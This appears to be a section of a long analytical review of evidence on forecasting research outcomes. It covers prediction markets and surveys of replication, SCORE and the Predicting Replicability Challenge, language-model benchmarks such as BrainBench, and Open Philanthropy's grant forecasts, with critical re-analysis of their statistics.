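### Surveys and structured discussion

A survey is simpler. Each participant states the probability that a finding will replicate, and the researchers average the answers.

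The repliCATS project, led by Fiona Fidler at the University of Melbourne, adds a group discussion. Its participants follow the IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"). They read the paper and privately write down a lowest plausible probability, a highest one and a best estimate, with their reasons. They then see what the rest of the group wrote, discuss it, and privately revise their numbers. A formula combines the revised estimates, so the group doesn't have to agree. *repliCATS-SCORE*, which describes the project's data, lists 38 ways of combining them.

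### Four projects and 103 findings

Gordon and colleagues combined the forecasts from four large replication projects in psychology, economics and social science. Most traders were academics who had heard about the prediction markets through blogs, mailing lists and Twitter. They filled in a survey and then traded for about two weeks. A forecast counted as correct if it was at or above 50% for a finding that replicated, or below 50% for one that didn't.

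| Project | Findings | Replicated | Average market price | Market correct | Survey correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility Project: Psychology | 40 | 38% | 0.56 | 70% | 58% |
| Experimental Economics Replication Project | 18 | 61% | 0.75 | 61% | 61% |
| Many Labs 2 (psychology) | 24 | 46% | 0.64 | 75% | 67% |
| Social Science Replication Project | 21 | 62% | 0.63 | 86% | 86% |
| All four | 103 | 49% | 0.63 | 73% | 66% |

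Market prices had a correlation of 0.58 with the outcomes. This is far higher than any correlation between grant scores and citations, but the tasks are too different to conclude that these forecasters were better judges. Always predicting failure would have been right 51% of the time, about 22 percentage points less than the markets. In the economics project, the markets did no better than always predicting success.

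Traders were too optimistic. The average price implied that 63% of the findings would replicate, but 49% did. As a result, low prices predicted failure much more reliably than high prices predicted replication. Only three of the 31 findings priced below 0.50 replicated, while 25 of the 72 priced higher failed. Gordon and colleagues point out that some of the failures in the two earliest projects may have been false negatives, because those replications had limited statistical power. Their samples could have been too small to detect real effects that were smaller than first reported.

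The published averages, spreads and correlations imply a Brier score of about 0.19 for the markets, compared with 0.25 for always answering 50%. Subtracting 14 percentage points from every price would have lowered the markets' score to about 0.17, but a forecaster would have had to know the size of the bias beforehand.

### Twenty-eight classic studies

Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues (2026), in *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes*, tried the same methods on well-known studies of social psychology and decision making, with a median of more than 1,000 citations. Students at the University of Hong Kong ran the replications, and early-career researchers later checked and wrote up about half of them. Each trader got 10,000 points, worth $50, to bet over two weeks. Unused points earned nothing.

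Prices implied a 70% replication rate, and 57% of the studies replicated. The gap is about as large as in the earlier projects, though with 28 studies it could be chance. The correlation between prices and outcomes was 0.43, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.07 to 0.69, so the true correlation could be close to zero or higher than the 0.58 that Gordon and colleagues found. The observed correlation was 0.08 for the first 12 studies and 0.56 for the other 16, which illustrates how unstable estimates from such small samples are.

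The markets got 18 of the 28 right, compared with 16 for always predicting success. Their Brier score was 0.22, against about 0.245 for someone who knew only the overall replication rate. Chandrashekar and colleagues did not preregister their analysis, and eight of the forecasts were unusually complicated because several results had to hold up for the replication to count as a success. They conclude that forecasts can complement replications but can't replace them.

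### Do markets beat surveys?

Markets cost more to run than surveys, so one would want them to be clearly better. The evidence for that is weak.

In the pooled data, the market and survey forecasts fell on opposite sides of 50% for only 11 of the 103 findings, and the market was right about nine of these. If the two methods were equally good, a split at least this uneven would still happen about 6% of the time. In the test on 28 studies, each method got 18 right.

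Gordon and colleagues found a clearer advantage for the markets when they measured absolute error, the distance between the forecast and the outcome, which averaged 0.384 for the markets and 0.423 for the surveys. But absolute error favours forecasts that are more extreme than the forecaster's actual belief. Someone who believes a finding has a 70% chance of replicating can expect an error of 0.42 if they forecast 70%, but only 0.30 if they forecast 100%. Market prices were more extreme than survey averages, which gave them an advantage on this measure. When Gordon and colleagues replaced the survey's average probability with the share of respondents who thought success more likely than failure, the survey's error fell to 0.39 and most of the gap disappeared.

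The Brier score doesn't reward exaggerated forecasts. In the 28-study test, the markets' advantage on absolute error was 0.05, which was probably not due to chance. Their advantage on the Brier score was 0.02, which could easily have been due to chance.

Markets and surveys also rank findings in nearly the same order. Their forecasts had a correlation of 0.85 in the pooled data and 0.82 in the 28-study test. *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market* (Holzmeister and colleagues, 2025) found a correlation of 0.90 across 41 experiments. Forecasts this similar must contain mostly the same information.

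All these comparisons share a problem, which is that the same people answered the survey and then traded, and the prospect of betting real money may have made them take the survey more seriously. Chandrashekar and colleagues suggest randomising the order to test this. Until someone does, a survey looks like the better choice for most purposes. A team that prefers a market can probably keep it short, since about 65% of the improvement in accuracy in the pooled data came within the first hour of trading.

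### The SCORE programme

SCORE (Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence) was a much larger attempt to measure and predict replicability. DARPA, the US military's research agency, funded it. The work began in 2019, and the main results came out in April 2026. COS, which coordinated the replications, drew claims from 3,900 papers published between 2009 and 2018 in 62 social and behavioural science journals.

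Tyner and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, report attempts to replicate 274 claims from 164 of these papers. The replication rate was 55.1% by claim and 49.3% by paper. The rate by paper weights all papers equally, so a paper with three of its four tested claims replicated counts as 0.75. The rate by claim is higher because it gives more weight to papers with several tested claims, which tended to do better.

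Both rates use the standard definition of success, a significant result with the same pattern as the original. Tyner and colleagues also tried 12 other definitions, and the rate by paper ranged from 28.6% to 74.8%. Under the strictest of the 13, a replication succeeded only if the original estimate fell within its confidence interval. Many original estimates fell outside it, since the median effect, measured as a correlation, dropped from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. Forecasters who predict significance well may therefore predict effect size poorly, and effect size often matters more to someone who wants to use the finding.

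Two teams collected human forecasts for 3,000 of the papers. Replication Markets used prediction markets and surveys with rewards for accuracy, and repliCATS used structured discussion. *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science papers* (Mody and colleagues, 2026) compared the forecasts with the results of 37 high-powered replications. Both teams had a median AUC of 0.76. Replication Markets classified a median of 73% of findings correctly and repliCATS 68%, a difference of about two findings.

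The forecasters judged thousands of papers, but the evidence about their accuracy comes from about 1% of those papers. If around half of the 37 findings replicated, the standard error of an AUC of 0.76 is about 0.08, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6 to 0.9. The result agrees with those of the earlier projects but does not make the estimate of accuracy much more precise.

COS's press release, *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), gives higher success rates of 76% and 78%, "by best performing metric". These match the top of the ranges that Mody and colleagues report, 68–76% for Replication Markets and 59–78% for repliCATS, though the press release lists repliCATS first and so seems to have swapped the two figures. The medians are a better guide, because the method that scores best out of many was probably helped by luck, and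 with only 37 findings, one lucky classification adds almost three percentage points.

### Automated forecasts

SCORE also paid three teams to build automated systems. One system filled a prediction market with trading bots. Others used features of the paper, networks of linked facts or an analysis of the paper's arguments. All predate current language models. *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* (Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) reports that the systems' scores roughly matched the spread of human judgements but failed to separate claims that replicated from claims that didn't. The teams had designed the systems to predict expert judgements, partly because there were few replication outcomes to train on. A system trained this way can learn what experts usually say about papers without learning when the experts are right.

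COS then ran the Predicting Replicability Challenge, which was open to anyone. Teams received the text of each claim, details of the paper and, where available, the effect size and p-value. They could use any automated method, including language models, to estimate the probability that each claim would replicate.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams | 10 | 15 | 15 |
| Claims scored | 132 | 130 | 41 |
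| Claims that replicated | 52% | 55% | 46% |
| Teams with a Brier score better than 0.25 | 0 | 15 | 8 |
| Gap in replication rate between the top and bottom fifths of predictions | 4 points | 45 points | 32 points |

According to COS's account of the first round (2025), every team scored better than random numbers but worse than a constant answer of 50%. A model that has learned nothing can easily produce this result, because varying the answers without information adds error. For example, uninformative predictions that average 50% with a standard deviation of 20 points have an expected Brier score of 0.29, compared with 0.25 for a constant 50%.

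For the second round, COS gave the teams the first round's outcomes as extra training data. Every team's best entry now beat 0.25. According to *Predicting Replicability Challenge*, a preprint on the first two rounds, the median AUC rose from 0.53 to 0.66 and median accuracy from 51% to 63%. The best models roughly matched or beat earlier predictions for the same claims, depending on the comparison. The typical entry still had a lower AUC than SCORE's human forecasters, although the two figures come from different sets of claims.

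In the third round, only 8 of the 15 teams beat the baseline. The predictions still separated stronger claims from weaker ones, but many were overconfident, and the claims rated most likely to replicate did so much less often than predicted. COS suggests that teams had become used to the higher replication rates of earlier rounds. That can explain only a small part of the bad scores, because making every forecast nine percentage points too high adds less than 0.01 to the Brier score.

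A change of subject may have mattered more. The first two rounds drew on SCORE, while the third used a separate project on health behaviour, so the models may have learned patterns that didn't apply to the third. Luck could also have put a team above or below the baseline, since the standard error of a Brier score over 41 claims is about 0.03 for a model that always answers 30% or 70%.

All these results slightly overstate the teams' accuracy, because each team could submit up to three sets of predictions and COS reported the best. COS wants models to score consistently below 0.20 before anyone relies on them to assess research. It promised a fuller analysis for autumn 2026, including a comparison with SCORE's automated systems. At the start of September, the third-round results were the latest it had published on the challenge.

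### Markets that mix people and programs

If people and programs make different mistakes, combining their forecasts could help. Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*, had both trade in the same markets. They trained the programs on 402 past replications, using 41 features of each paper, such as its statistics and its authors' records. In April 2023 the programs traded alongside academics for 12 hours on each of 30 SCORE findings, five from each of six fields. For comparison, the researchers also ran markets with only programs for all 30 findings and with only people for 15.

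They conclude that, with a few exceptions, the mixed markets matched or outperformed the programs. But the final prices they list show that neither forecast well. The programs on their own priced every finding between 0.61 and 0.76, so they predicted success every time and were right on 17 of the 30. The mixed markets were right on 16. The Brier scores work out at 0.249 for the programs and 0.246 for the mixed markets, barely better than the 0.25 for always answering 50%.

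Markets that mixed people and programs had lower average errors in four of the six fields, most clearly in political science. In psychology, markets with only human traders had by far the lowest error. Each field had only five findings, so one surprising replication could change which kind of market did better. The experiment also provides little evidence about what newer language models could contribute, because its trading programs were much simpler.

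### Do experts forecast better than beginners?

*Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* (Marcoci et al., 2025) compared forecasts by 98 people with research experience, mostly graduate students and working researchers, with forecasts by 88 beginners, nearly all undergraduates. Both groups used the IDEA protocol to judge whether 100 claims from preprints about the pandemic would replicate. Researchers later completed 29 replications with enough statistical power to count, and 19 succeeded.

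After discussion, the average beginner classified 69% of claims correctly and the average experienced participant 61%. When the researchers combined the estimates within each discussion group, accuracy was 66% for beginners and 64% for experienced participants. Scores on a quiz about statistics and replication were not reliably related to accuracy. Beginners changed their minds more after discussion than experienced participants did, and more often in the right direction.

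Marcoci and colleagues conclude that both groups had some ability to do better than chance, which they define as 50%. That is a low standard here, since anyone who predicted success every time would have been right about 19 of the 29 claims, or 66%. The forecasts' correlations with the outcomes were 0.18 for beginners and 0.25 for experienced participants, neither of them distinguishable from zero. Beginners therefore did about as well as experienced participants, but neither group showed much skill. This doesn't establish that expertise is useless for forecasting replications in general, because few of the experienced participants knew the subjects, which included lockdown humour in Italy and deaths among older people in Mexico.

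Subject knowledge doesn't guarantee good forecasts either. Marcoci and colleagues describe an earlier survey in which experts predicted whether replications of five cancer experiments in mice would find a significant effect. The experts had written about 90 papers each on average, but only 30% of their predictions were correct. None of the five experiments replicated, so the experts were far too optimistic. Five experiments are too few to say how often experts misjudge replications this badly.

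### What the forecasts rely on

When Chakravorti and colleagues asked their traders how they had decided, most said they relied on whether they already believed the finding. Some followed price movements instead, and some said they had no clear strategy.

How plausible a finding sounds helps somewhat in predicting whether it will replicate. *Laypeople Can Predict Which Social Science Studies Replicate* (Hoogeveen, Sarafoglou and Wagenmakers, 2019) asked 233 people without a psychology PhD to judge 27 prominent findings. Participants who read only a short description were right 59% of the time, according to Marcoci and colleagues. Those who were also told the strength of the original statistical evidence were right 67% of the time.

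The best-studied statistical evidence is the original p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no real effect. A smaller p-value should make replication more likely. If the original study estimated the effect exactly right, a replication of the same size has about a 50% chance of reaching significance when the original p-value was 0.05, and about an 80% chance when it was 0.005. Replications usually have larger samples, which raises both figures, while exaggerated original estimates lower them.

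Sample size helps show which estimates are exaggerated. With 40 participants, a correlation has to be at least about 0.31 to be significant, while with 400, about 0.10 is enough. If the true correlation is 0.10, which was the median in SCORE's replications, a study of 40 people can reach significance only if it overestimates the effect about threefold or more.

Gordon and colleagues found that 74% of findings with p-values of 0.005 or less replicated (34 of 46), compared with 28% of the others (16 of 57). A rule that predicts replication whenever the p-value is 0.005 or less would therefore have classified 75 of the 103 findings correctly, as many as the prediction markets did. The cutoff came from an earlier proposal for stricter statistical standards, so nobody had tuned it to these findings.

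Market prices still correlated more strongly with outcomes than the rule did (0.58 against 0.46), partly because a price can take any value and the rule allows only two. But traders could also see the p-values, and much of their apparent insight may have come from reading them.

The COVID-19 preprints allow a more direct check, because a separate team ran prediction markets on the same claims and set each starting price from the p-value. Marcoci and colleagues report that these starting prices classified 76% of the 29 claims correctly. After trading, the final prices classified 69% correctly. This difference of two claims is too small to show that trading made the forecasts worse, but there is no sign that it made them better. A journal or funder deciding which published findings to replicate could start with the p-value, which costs nothing, and ask for human forecasts only if they improve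 on it.

None of this helps someone choose between research proposals, because a study that hasn't been run has no p-value. *Using prediction markets to predict the outcomes*, which studied forecasts of new social-science experiments, suggests that the lack of p-values is one reason its forecasters did much worse than those who predicted replications.

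## Forecasts of experiments not yet run and ideas not yet tested

Several research teams have asked people and language models to make predictions before seeing any results, which puts them closer to a funder's position. Most of these predictions are about something much narrower than impact, such as whether a hypothesis will hold up or which of two methods will score higher on a test.

### Predicting how hard people will work

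For *Predicting Experimental Results*, DellaVigna and Pope (2017) asked 208 academics, mostly economists and psychologists, to forecast the results of a large experiment. Nearly 10,000 online workers had each received a dollar to press two keys in turn for ten minutes, scoring a point for every pair of presses. The experiment's 18 versions differed only in one paragraph of the instructions. Some versions paid a bonus for points, while others relied on motives such as comparison with other workers or a donation to charity. The academics saw the average score in three versions and predicted it for the other 15. DellaVigna and Pope did not look at the full results until they had collected the forecasts.

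The academics' average forecast had a correlation of 0.77 with the results and missed by 94 points on average, about 5% of a typical score. With only 15 versions, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation is wide, from about 0.43 to 0.92. The forecasts also understated the differences between versions. For every extra 100 points a version produced, the average forecast rose by only 53.

Individual academics did much worse. They missed by 169 points on average, and 96% of them were less accurate than the average forecast. Combining the forecasts of just five people cut the error to 114 points, and combining 20 cut it to 99. DellaVigna and Pope explain this with a simple model, in which person $i$'s forecast for version $j$ is

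$$\text{forecast}_{ij} = \text{result}_j + \eta_j + v_i + \varepsilon_{ij}.$$

Here $\eta_j$ is a mistake about version $j$ that everyone shares, $v_i$ is person $i$'s tendency to guess too high or too low on every version, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is random error. As with grant reviewers, averaging can't remove the shared mistakes, so the full group of 208 was only six points more accurate than a group of 20.

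These forecasters had help that a grant reviewer lacks. All the versions used the same simple task, and from the three known scores the forecasters could estimate how much of it people would do and how strongly people responded to money.

### Twenty-two hypotheses about innovation

A prediction market on new social-science experiments gave worse results. DARPA's Next Generation Social Science programme (NGS2) used an online game with 3,293 players to test what makes groups more willing to innovate. *Using prediction markets to predict the outcomes* reports that 39 people, nearly all academics, bet on 22 of the programme's hypotheses in late 2019, before the experiments began. A hypothesis counted as supported if the effect went in the predicted direction and the data were at least ten times as likely under the hypothesis as under the assumption of no effect.

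Market prices implied that about 13 of the 22 hypotheses would be supported, but only six were. The prices favored the correct outcome for 11 hypotheses, while always predicting failure would have been correct for 16. The published prices have a Brier score of 0.27, where lower is better. Always answering 50% would have scored 0.25, and assigning every hypothesis the actual success rate would have scored 0.20.

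The traders were better at ranking the hypotheses than these figures suggest. Their prices had an AUC of 0.70, not far below the 0.76 that SCORE's forecasters achieved on replications. But with only six successes, the standard error is about 0.13, so their ability to rank hypotheses could be anywhere from useless to excellent. Their clearest failure was overoptimism. Lowering every price by 31 percentage points would have brought the Brier score down to about 0.18, slightly better than forecasting the actual success rate for every hypothesis. A funder who took such forecasts at face value would expect far too many projects to work, even if the forecasts ranked the projects usefully.

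Traders also bet on the size of each effect, and the rank correlation between their forecasts and the results was 0.26, which is not statistically significant. Fifteen of the 22 effects were smaller than 0.1 standard deviations and three were larger than 1, but no forecast was above 0.8. Forecasts of new experiments are sometimes more accurate. In an earlier project cited in the same paper, survey forecasts of effect sizes in new studies had a correlation of 0.71 with the results.

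### Picking the real abstract

Language models beat human experts at a test called BrainBench. Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, took 200 abstracts published in the *Journal of Neuroscience* in 2023 and wrote a second version of each, with the same background and methods but a different result. The test is to pick the original. The 171 neuroscientists who took part judged which result was more plausible. A language model's answer was the version whose wording was more probable according to the model.

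The neuroscientists were right 63.4% of the time, and 15 language models averaged 81.4%. Luo and colleagues found no sign that the models had memorised the abstracts. When they gave the models only the sentences that differed between the two versions of each abstract, accuracy dropped sharply, so the models had also been using information about the background and methods.

Still, BrainBench doesn't quite test forecasting. As with Gong and colleagues' pitches, the scientists already knew the result when they chose how to introduce it, so an edited result could clash with the rest of the text in ways that have little to do with neuroscience. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) found that models trained on scientific text in reverse order also scored very well on BrainBench, and concluded that language models are general pattern learners. This doesn't make their success spurious, but it does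 suggest that a model can score highly without reasoning about an experiment the way a neuroscientist would.

The models also had difficulty with different questions than the neuroscientists did. The average correlation in how difficult the abstracts were was 0.75 between one model and another, but only 0.15 between models and people. A person and a model working together might therefore do better than either alone.

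### Which of two AI methods will win

*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) uses a task closer to choosing between proposals. A judge reads descriptions of two methods with the same goal, such as two ways of jailbreaking a chatbot (getting it to break its safety rules), and predicts which will win on more benchmarks, out of at least three. Wen and colleagues consider BrainBench easy by comparison, because its two options differ only in their endings.

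Wen and colleagues collected methods and results from AI conference papers, pairing methods that the same paper had compared. A language model wrote descriptions of the methods, with instructions to leave out any results. The researchers then trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs and tested it on another 1,585. In every test pair, at least one method had appeared after June 2024, when GPT-4.1's training data ended. The system could also search for earlier papers on related ideas.

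For comparison, 25 researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with text, judged 45 of the test pairs. Five researchers judged each pair, spending about nine minutes on it, and their majority view counted as the group's answer. The table shows the results, with 95% confidence intervals calculated from the number of pairs.

| Judge | Pairs | Correct | 95% interval |
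|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of five experts | 45 | 48.9% | 35–63% |
| Best expert on each topic | 45 | 60.0% | 45–73% |
| Trained model | 45 | 64.4% | 50–77% |
| Trained model, all published pairs | 1,585 | 77.0% | 75–79% |
| Trained model, unpublished ideas | 33 | 63.6% | 47–78% |

The model was right on 29 pairs and the experts on 22, a difference that Wen and colleagues call a large margin. It would be statistically significant at the usual 5% level only if there were nine or fewer pairs that one side got right and the other got wrong. If their mistakes were unrelated, there would be about 23 such pairs. The experts' true accuracy could also be as high as 60%, which would be useful to a funder.

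The 45 pairs may also have been unusually hard. Wen and colleagues call them a "challenging" subset, although the only selection method they describe is sampling from five popular topics. The trained model did worse on these pairs than on the full test. If its true accuracy on such pairs were 77%, it would get 29 or fewer right only about 4% of the time. The experts might therefore have scored better on the full test.

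Even so, the experts' answers show no sign of skill. The 60% for the best expert on each topic isn't evidence of skill, because Wen and colleagues identified these experts by their scores on the same pairs. If five people tossed coins for nine pairs, the luckiest would get 69% right on average. The experts agreed with each other slightly more than chance would produce. An individual's answer matched the majority, which included their own vote, 75% of the time, compared with 69% for five people tossing coins. So the experts shared some opinions about what makes a method work, but those opinions didn't help them pick the winners.

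### What the model's score means

As in Tong and colleagues' tests, the model saw each pair in both orders and had to be right both times. Random guessing scores 25% under this rule, or 50% if the model sticks to the same arbitrary choice in both orders. GPT-4.1 scored about 51% before training, so Wen and colleagues say that untrained models did no better than random guessing, but that follows only if GPT-4.1 gave the same answer in both orders for nearly every pair. If it changed its answer on 30% of the pairs, for example, it would have been right on 73% of the rest. The experts judged each pair only once, so the rule made the test harder for the model than for them.

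A bigger problem with using published papers is that they usually present a new method that beats older ones, so a model could do well by recognising which method was the paper's own. Wen and colleagues checked for several such shortcuts. Accuracy was about the same whether the newer or the older method won, and adding the names of famous laboratories to the losing method's description made little difference. They also had a language model propose hundreds of other features that might distinguish the trained model's choices, such as complexity, and tested 289 of them. On average, the trained model was right 81% of the time when such a feature pointed to the winner and 69% when it pointed to the loser. The trained model seems to use some of these features, but it doesn't depend on them.

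As with the models trained on journal rankings, the data leave out ideas that never led to a publication. Even the losing methods in this test were mostly established enough to be used as comparisons, and researchers often adjust a new method until it works before they describe it.

The 33 unpublished pairs avoid this problem. They came from an earlier study in which NLP researchers and a language model proposed new ways of prompting language models. Other researchers then spent an average of 103 hours carrying out each idea. The trained model correctly predicted whether the new idea would beat a standard method in 21 of the 33 pairs. A model with a true accuracy of 77% would get 21 or fewer right about 6% of the time, and someone tossing a coin would get 21 or more right about 8% of the time. Wen and colleagues don't report how many of the new ideas won. If 21 of them lost, predicting that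 the new idea would lose every time would have matched the model's score.

### The same task with smaller models

Predicting which of two methods will score higher doesn't seem to require a large commercial model. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, trained open models with 8 billion parameters on pairs of NLP methods from public leaderboards. Their most accurate model got 77.1% of 869 test pairs right, while GPT-5, which they had not trained for the task, got 61.1%. Accuracy rose with the gap between the two methods' scores, from 71% at about one standard deviation to 86% at about two.

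But the methods in the test came from the same years as those in the training data, so this did not test whether the models could forecast the future. They may have learned which kinds of method were winning in each period. They did worse on data from elsewhere. The best small model scored 67.5% on Wen and colleagues' test pairs, almost ten percentage points below that group's own system. No model reached 50% on 705 pairs from other areas, such as speech synthesis and predicting the properties of molecules. Mule and colleagues used the same two-order rule, so a score just under 50% might reflect some skill or none, depending on how often the answers changed with the order.

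Mule and colleagues also trained some models to explain their choices. One of these models often gave superficial reasons, such as that a method was "more recent", although the descriptions contained no dates. A funder would have trouble checking such a model's reasoning.

### Ideas before and after somebody tried them

*The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) compared reviewers' ratings of research ideas with other reviewers' ratings of the finished projects. It used 43 ideas for NLP projects, 19 from human experts and 24 from a system built on the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The ideas came from the same earlier study as Wen and colleagues' unpublished pairs, and reviewers had already scored them as proposals. Si and colleagues randomly assigned each idea to a researcher interested in the topic, who had three months to carry it out and write a short paper. New reviewers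 then scored the papers and code from 1 to 10 without knowing whether an idea came from a person or the system.

| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The AI ideas scored significantly higher than the human ideas on all four measures when judged as proposals, but lower on all four once the projects were finished. Their scores fell more than those of the human ideas, with p-values from 0.001 to 0.025, which is strong evidence that reviewers had overrated the AI ideas relative to the human ones. The evidence that the human ideas were actually better is weak. None of the final gaps is statistically significant when each project counts once, so the two groups may have been equally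 good.

Reviewers of the proposals often assumed that the method would work. One wrote that an idea would be exciting "if the experiments show significant improvements". Reviewers of the finished projects could see whether the method had worked, and almost all took this into account. They also noticed problems that proposal reviewers had rarely mentioned, such as comparisons only with weak alternatives, unsuitable measures of success, high computing costs and results that might not apply elsewhere.

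Some of the drop might have come from how people carried out the ideas. Researchers spent 94 hours on the average AI idea and 113 on the average human one. They also replaced human evaluation with cheaper automated scoring in six of the AI projects and none of the human ones, although the planned human evaluation had been part of at least one idea's appeal. But the result held when Si and colleagues left out those six projects, and reviewers rated the code and the faithfulness to the original idea about the same for both groups.

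Within each group, an idea's score as a proposal mostly predicted its score as a project only weakly. For the AI ideas, the excitement scores of proposals and projects had a moderately negative correlation. But the groups had only 19 and 24 ideas, which makes the standard error of a correlation more than 0.2, so the reviewers may have had some ability to rank ideas that the study was too small to detect.

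In Si and colleagues' study, reviewers gave the ideas that seemed more novel higher scores than the results supported. Boudreau and colleagues suspected the opposite error at the medical school, where evaluators gave the most novel proposals low scores. A funder therefore can't assume that adding points for novelty will correct its reviewers' mistakes.

### Forecasting what researchers will work on

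Predicting which ideas will become popular is a separate task, closer to what models trained on citations do. In *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave language models a field's recent papers, asked for five ideas that researchers would pursue next, and checked whether papers from the following months matched. When the models worked from a summary of recent papers, at least one of a small model's ideas matched in 95% of cases, compared with 76% for GPT-4.1. The small model's ideas were also broader, which makes matches easier. Li and colleagues stress that a match is not evidence of an idea's scientific value.

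### When expertise helped

Expertise helped forecasters predict the general level of the scores, but not rank the versions. DellaVigna and Pope asked undergraduates, business students and online workers the same questions, and these groups missed the actual scores by more than the academics did. But individuals in all the groups ranked the versions about equally well, with an average correlation of about 0.4 between a person's ranking and the true one. The online workers' combined ranking had a correlation of 0.95 with the true ranking, compared with 0.83 for the academics.

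In the model above, someone who guesses 200 points too low on every version has a large $v_i$ and a large average error, but still ranks the versions correctly. Many of the online workers guessed too low in this way. A funder needs the ranking to choose between proposals, and the general level to decide whether a whole programme is worth its cost.

Among the academics, those with more citations, a higher rank or a paper on the topic were also no more accurate than the others. In the NGS2 market, people who rated their own expertise higher made no better survey forecasts. On BrainBench, answers from people who rated themselves in the top fifth for expertise on a question were right 66.2% of the time, compared with 63.4% overall. Most of Wen and colleagues' experts had published on the topic they judged. Their low score shows that the task was hard for experts, but the study had no group of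 beginners to compare them with, so it doesn't show whether beginners would have done as well.

A record of accurate forecasts identified good forecasters better than credentials did. In DellaVigna and Pope's study, people who predicted one version well tended to predict the others well, especially among the non-experts. DellaVigna and Pope used this pattern, along with measures such as confidence and time spent, to select a fifth of the undergraduates and PhD students. This group beat the academics by 15% on forecasts not used in the selection. The academics had expected highly cited colleagues to be more accurate and PhD students to be less accurate.

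Feedback may also explain why the trained models did so well. Wen and colleagues' model improved from about 51% to 77% after training on the outcomes of 6,000 comparisons. Few researchers test their predictions on nearly that many cases, and the papers they read leave out most failures. Nobody in these studies gave human experts the same practice. The experts also spent only about 15 minutes on all the versions of the key-pressing task, so people who study a proposal for several hours might make better use of what they know.

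## Forecasts made by AI safety funders and researchers

A funder's staff usually know a proposal better than the experts in those studies did, because they have talked to the applicant and written up the case for and against the grant. Some funders also ask staff to give probabilities for their predictions, which makes their judgement easier to check. The few published checks relevant to AI safety cover different outcomes, such as whether a grantee hired on time or whether a training method worked. None of them measures how much the research was used in later work.

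### Open Philanthropy's forecasts about its grants

Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) funds AI safety research alongside global health, farm animal welfare, biosecurity and other causes. Staff who recommend a grant can add predictions to their internal write-up. One prediction was a 70% chance that a grantee would have staff in at least two European countries besides the UK by January 2018. Prieto (2022) reports in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* that staff had made 2,850 forecasts by March 2022 and had scored 743 of them as true or false.

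Just over half of the 743 forecasts came true, and their Brier score was 0.217, against a baseline of 0.25. Prieto's workshop slides, *How accurate are Open Phil's predictions?* (2022), split the score into its parts:

$$\underbrace{0.004}_{\text{calibration error}} - \underbrace{0.037}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{0.250}_{\text{uncertainty}} = 0.217$$

Correcting the calibration error completely would have lowered the score only to 0.213. Resolution had much more room to improve. Because half the events came true, perfect foresight would have given a resolution of 0.25, and the staff achieved about 15% of that.

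| Stated probability | Forecasts | Came true |
|---|---|---|
| 0–20% | 86 | 17% |
| 20–40% | 133 | 33% |
| 40–60% | 251 | 53% |
| 60–80% | 224 | 67% |
| 80–100% | 49 | 80% |

A third of the forecasts were between 40% and 60%, which gives little indication of what will happen. Staff were overconfident when they felt nearly certain, since only five of the eight events they rated above 90% came true.

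The forecasts' AUC, calculated from the counts Prieto published, is about 0.71, compared with 0.54 for NIH scores and 0.76 for SCORE's replication forecasters. But Open Philanthropy's forecasts were about many different kinds of event, so their AUC doesn't show that staff could tell good grants from bad ones. Suppose an investigator makes the same two forecasts for every grant, a 90% chance that the grantee will hire someone and a 10% chance that it will win a government contract. These forecasts contain no information about which grant is better, but if both probabilities are right, they have a Brier score of 0.09 and a resolution of 0.16, more than four times the resolution of the staff's forecasts.

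Most of Prieto's examples are milestones of this kind, such as hiring analysts within a few months or securing more than 20 new pledges from companies to stop using eggs from caged hens. A few are closer to judgements of the work itself. One was a 75% chance that a trusted expert would rate a grantee's work "very good" after two years, and another was an 80% chance that Open Philanthropy would want to renew the grant. Prieto points out that an event's probability has nothing to do with its importance, so accurate forecasting doesn't guarantee good decisions. Like NIH's citation data, the forecasts cover only projects the funder chose to support.

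### Who scored the forecasts

The person who made a forecast usually scored it too, because they were also the grantee's main contact. Prieto worries that staff may have chosen easy questions or given themselves the benefit of the doubt, perhaps without realising it. Counting a doubtful outcome as a success lowers the penalty for a 70% forecast from 0.49 to 0.09. If staff did this for about 8% of such forecasts, it would explain the whole gap between 0.217 and 0.25. There is no evidence that they were this generous, but nobody outside the organisation checked the scoring.

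The scored forecasts weren't a random sample either. Of the 1,345 that were ready to score, staff hadn't yet scored 487 and had marked another 115 as not assessed, sometimes because the wording was too vague or checking would have taken too long. Many of the 487 concerned active grants, which staff normally scored only when considering a renewal. If active grants were doing better than average, the published figures would understate how often the predicted events happened.

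The results combine all of Open Philanthropy's cause areas. Prieto says that in three quarters of them, staff had Brier scores better than 0.25, the score for answering 50% every time. The published figures don't show whether AI safety was one of these.

Long-range forecasts were about as accurate as short-range ones, but only 13% of forecasts were about events four or more years away. Prieto suspects that staff avoided long-range questions that seemed too hard. He mentions that long-range forecasts were more accurate than short-range ones on PredictionBook, a website where users choose their own questions, but less accurate in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament whose organisers set the questions. So the Open Philanthropy data are weak evidence that its staff could foresee the results of a ten-year research programme.

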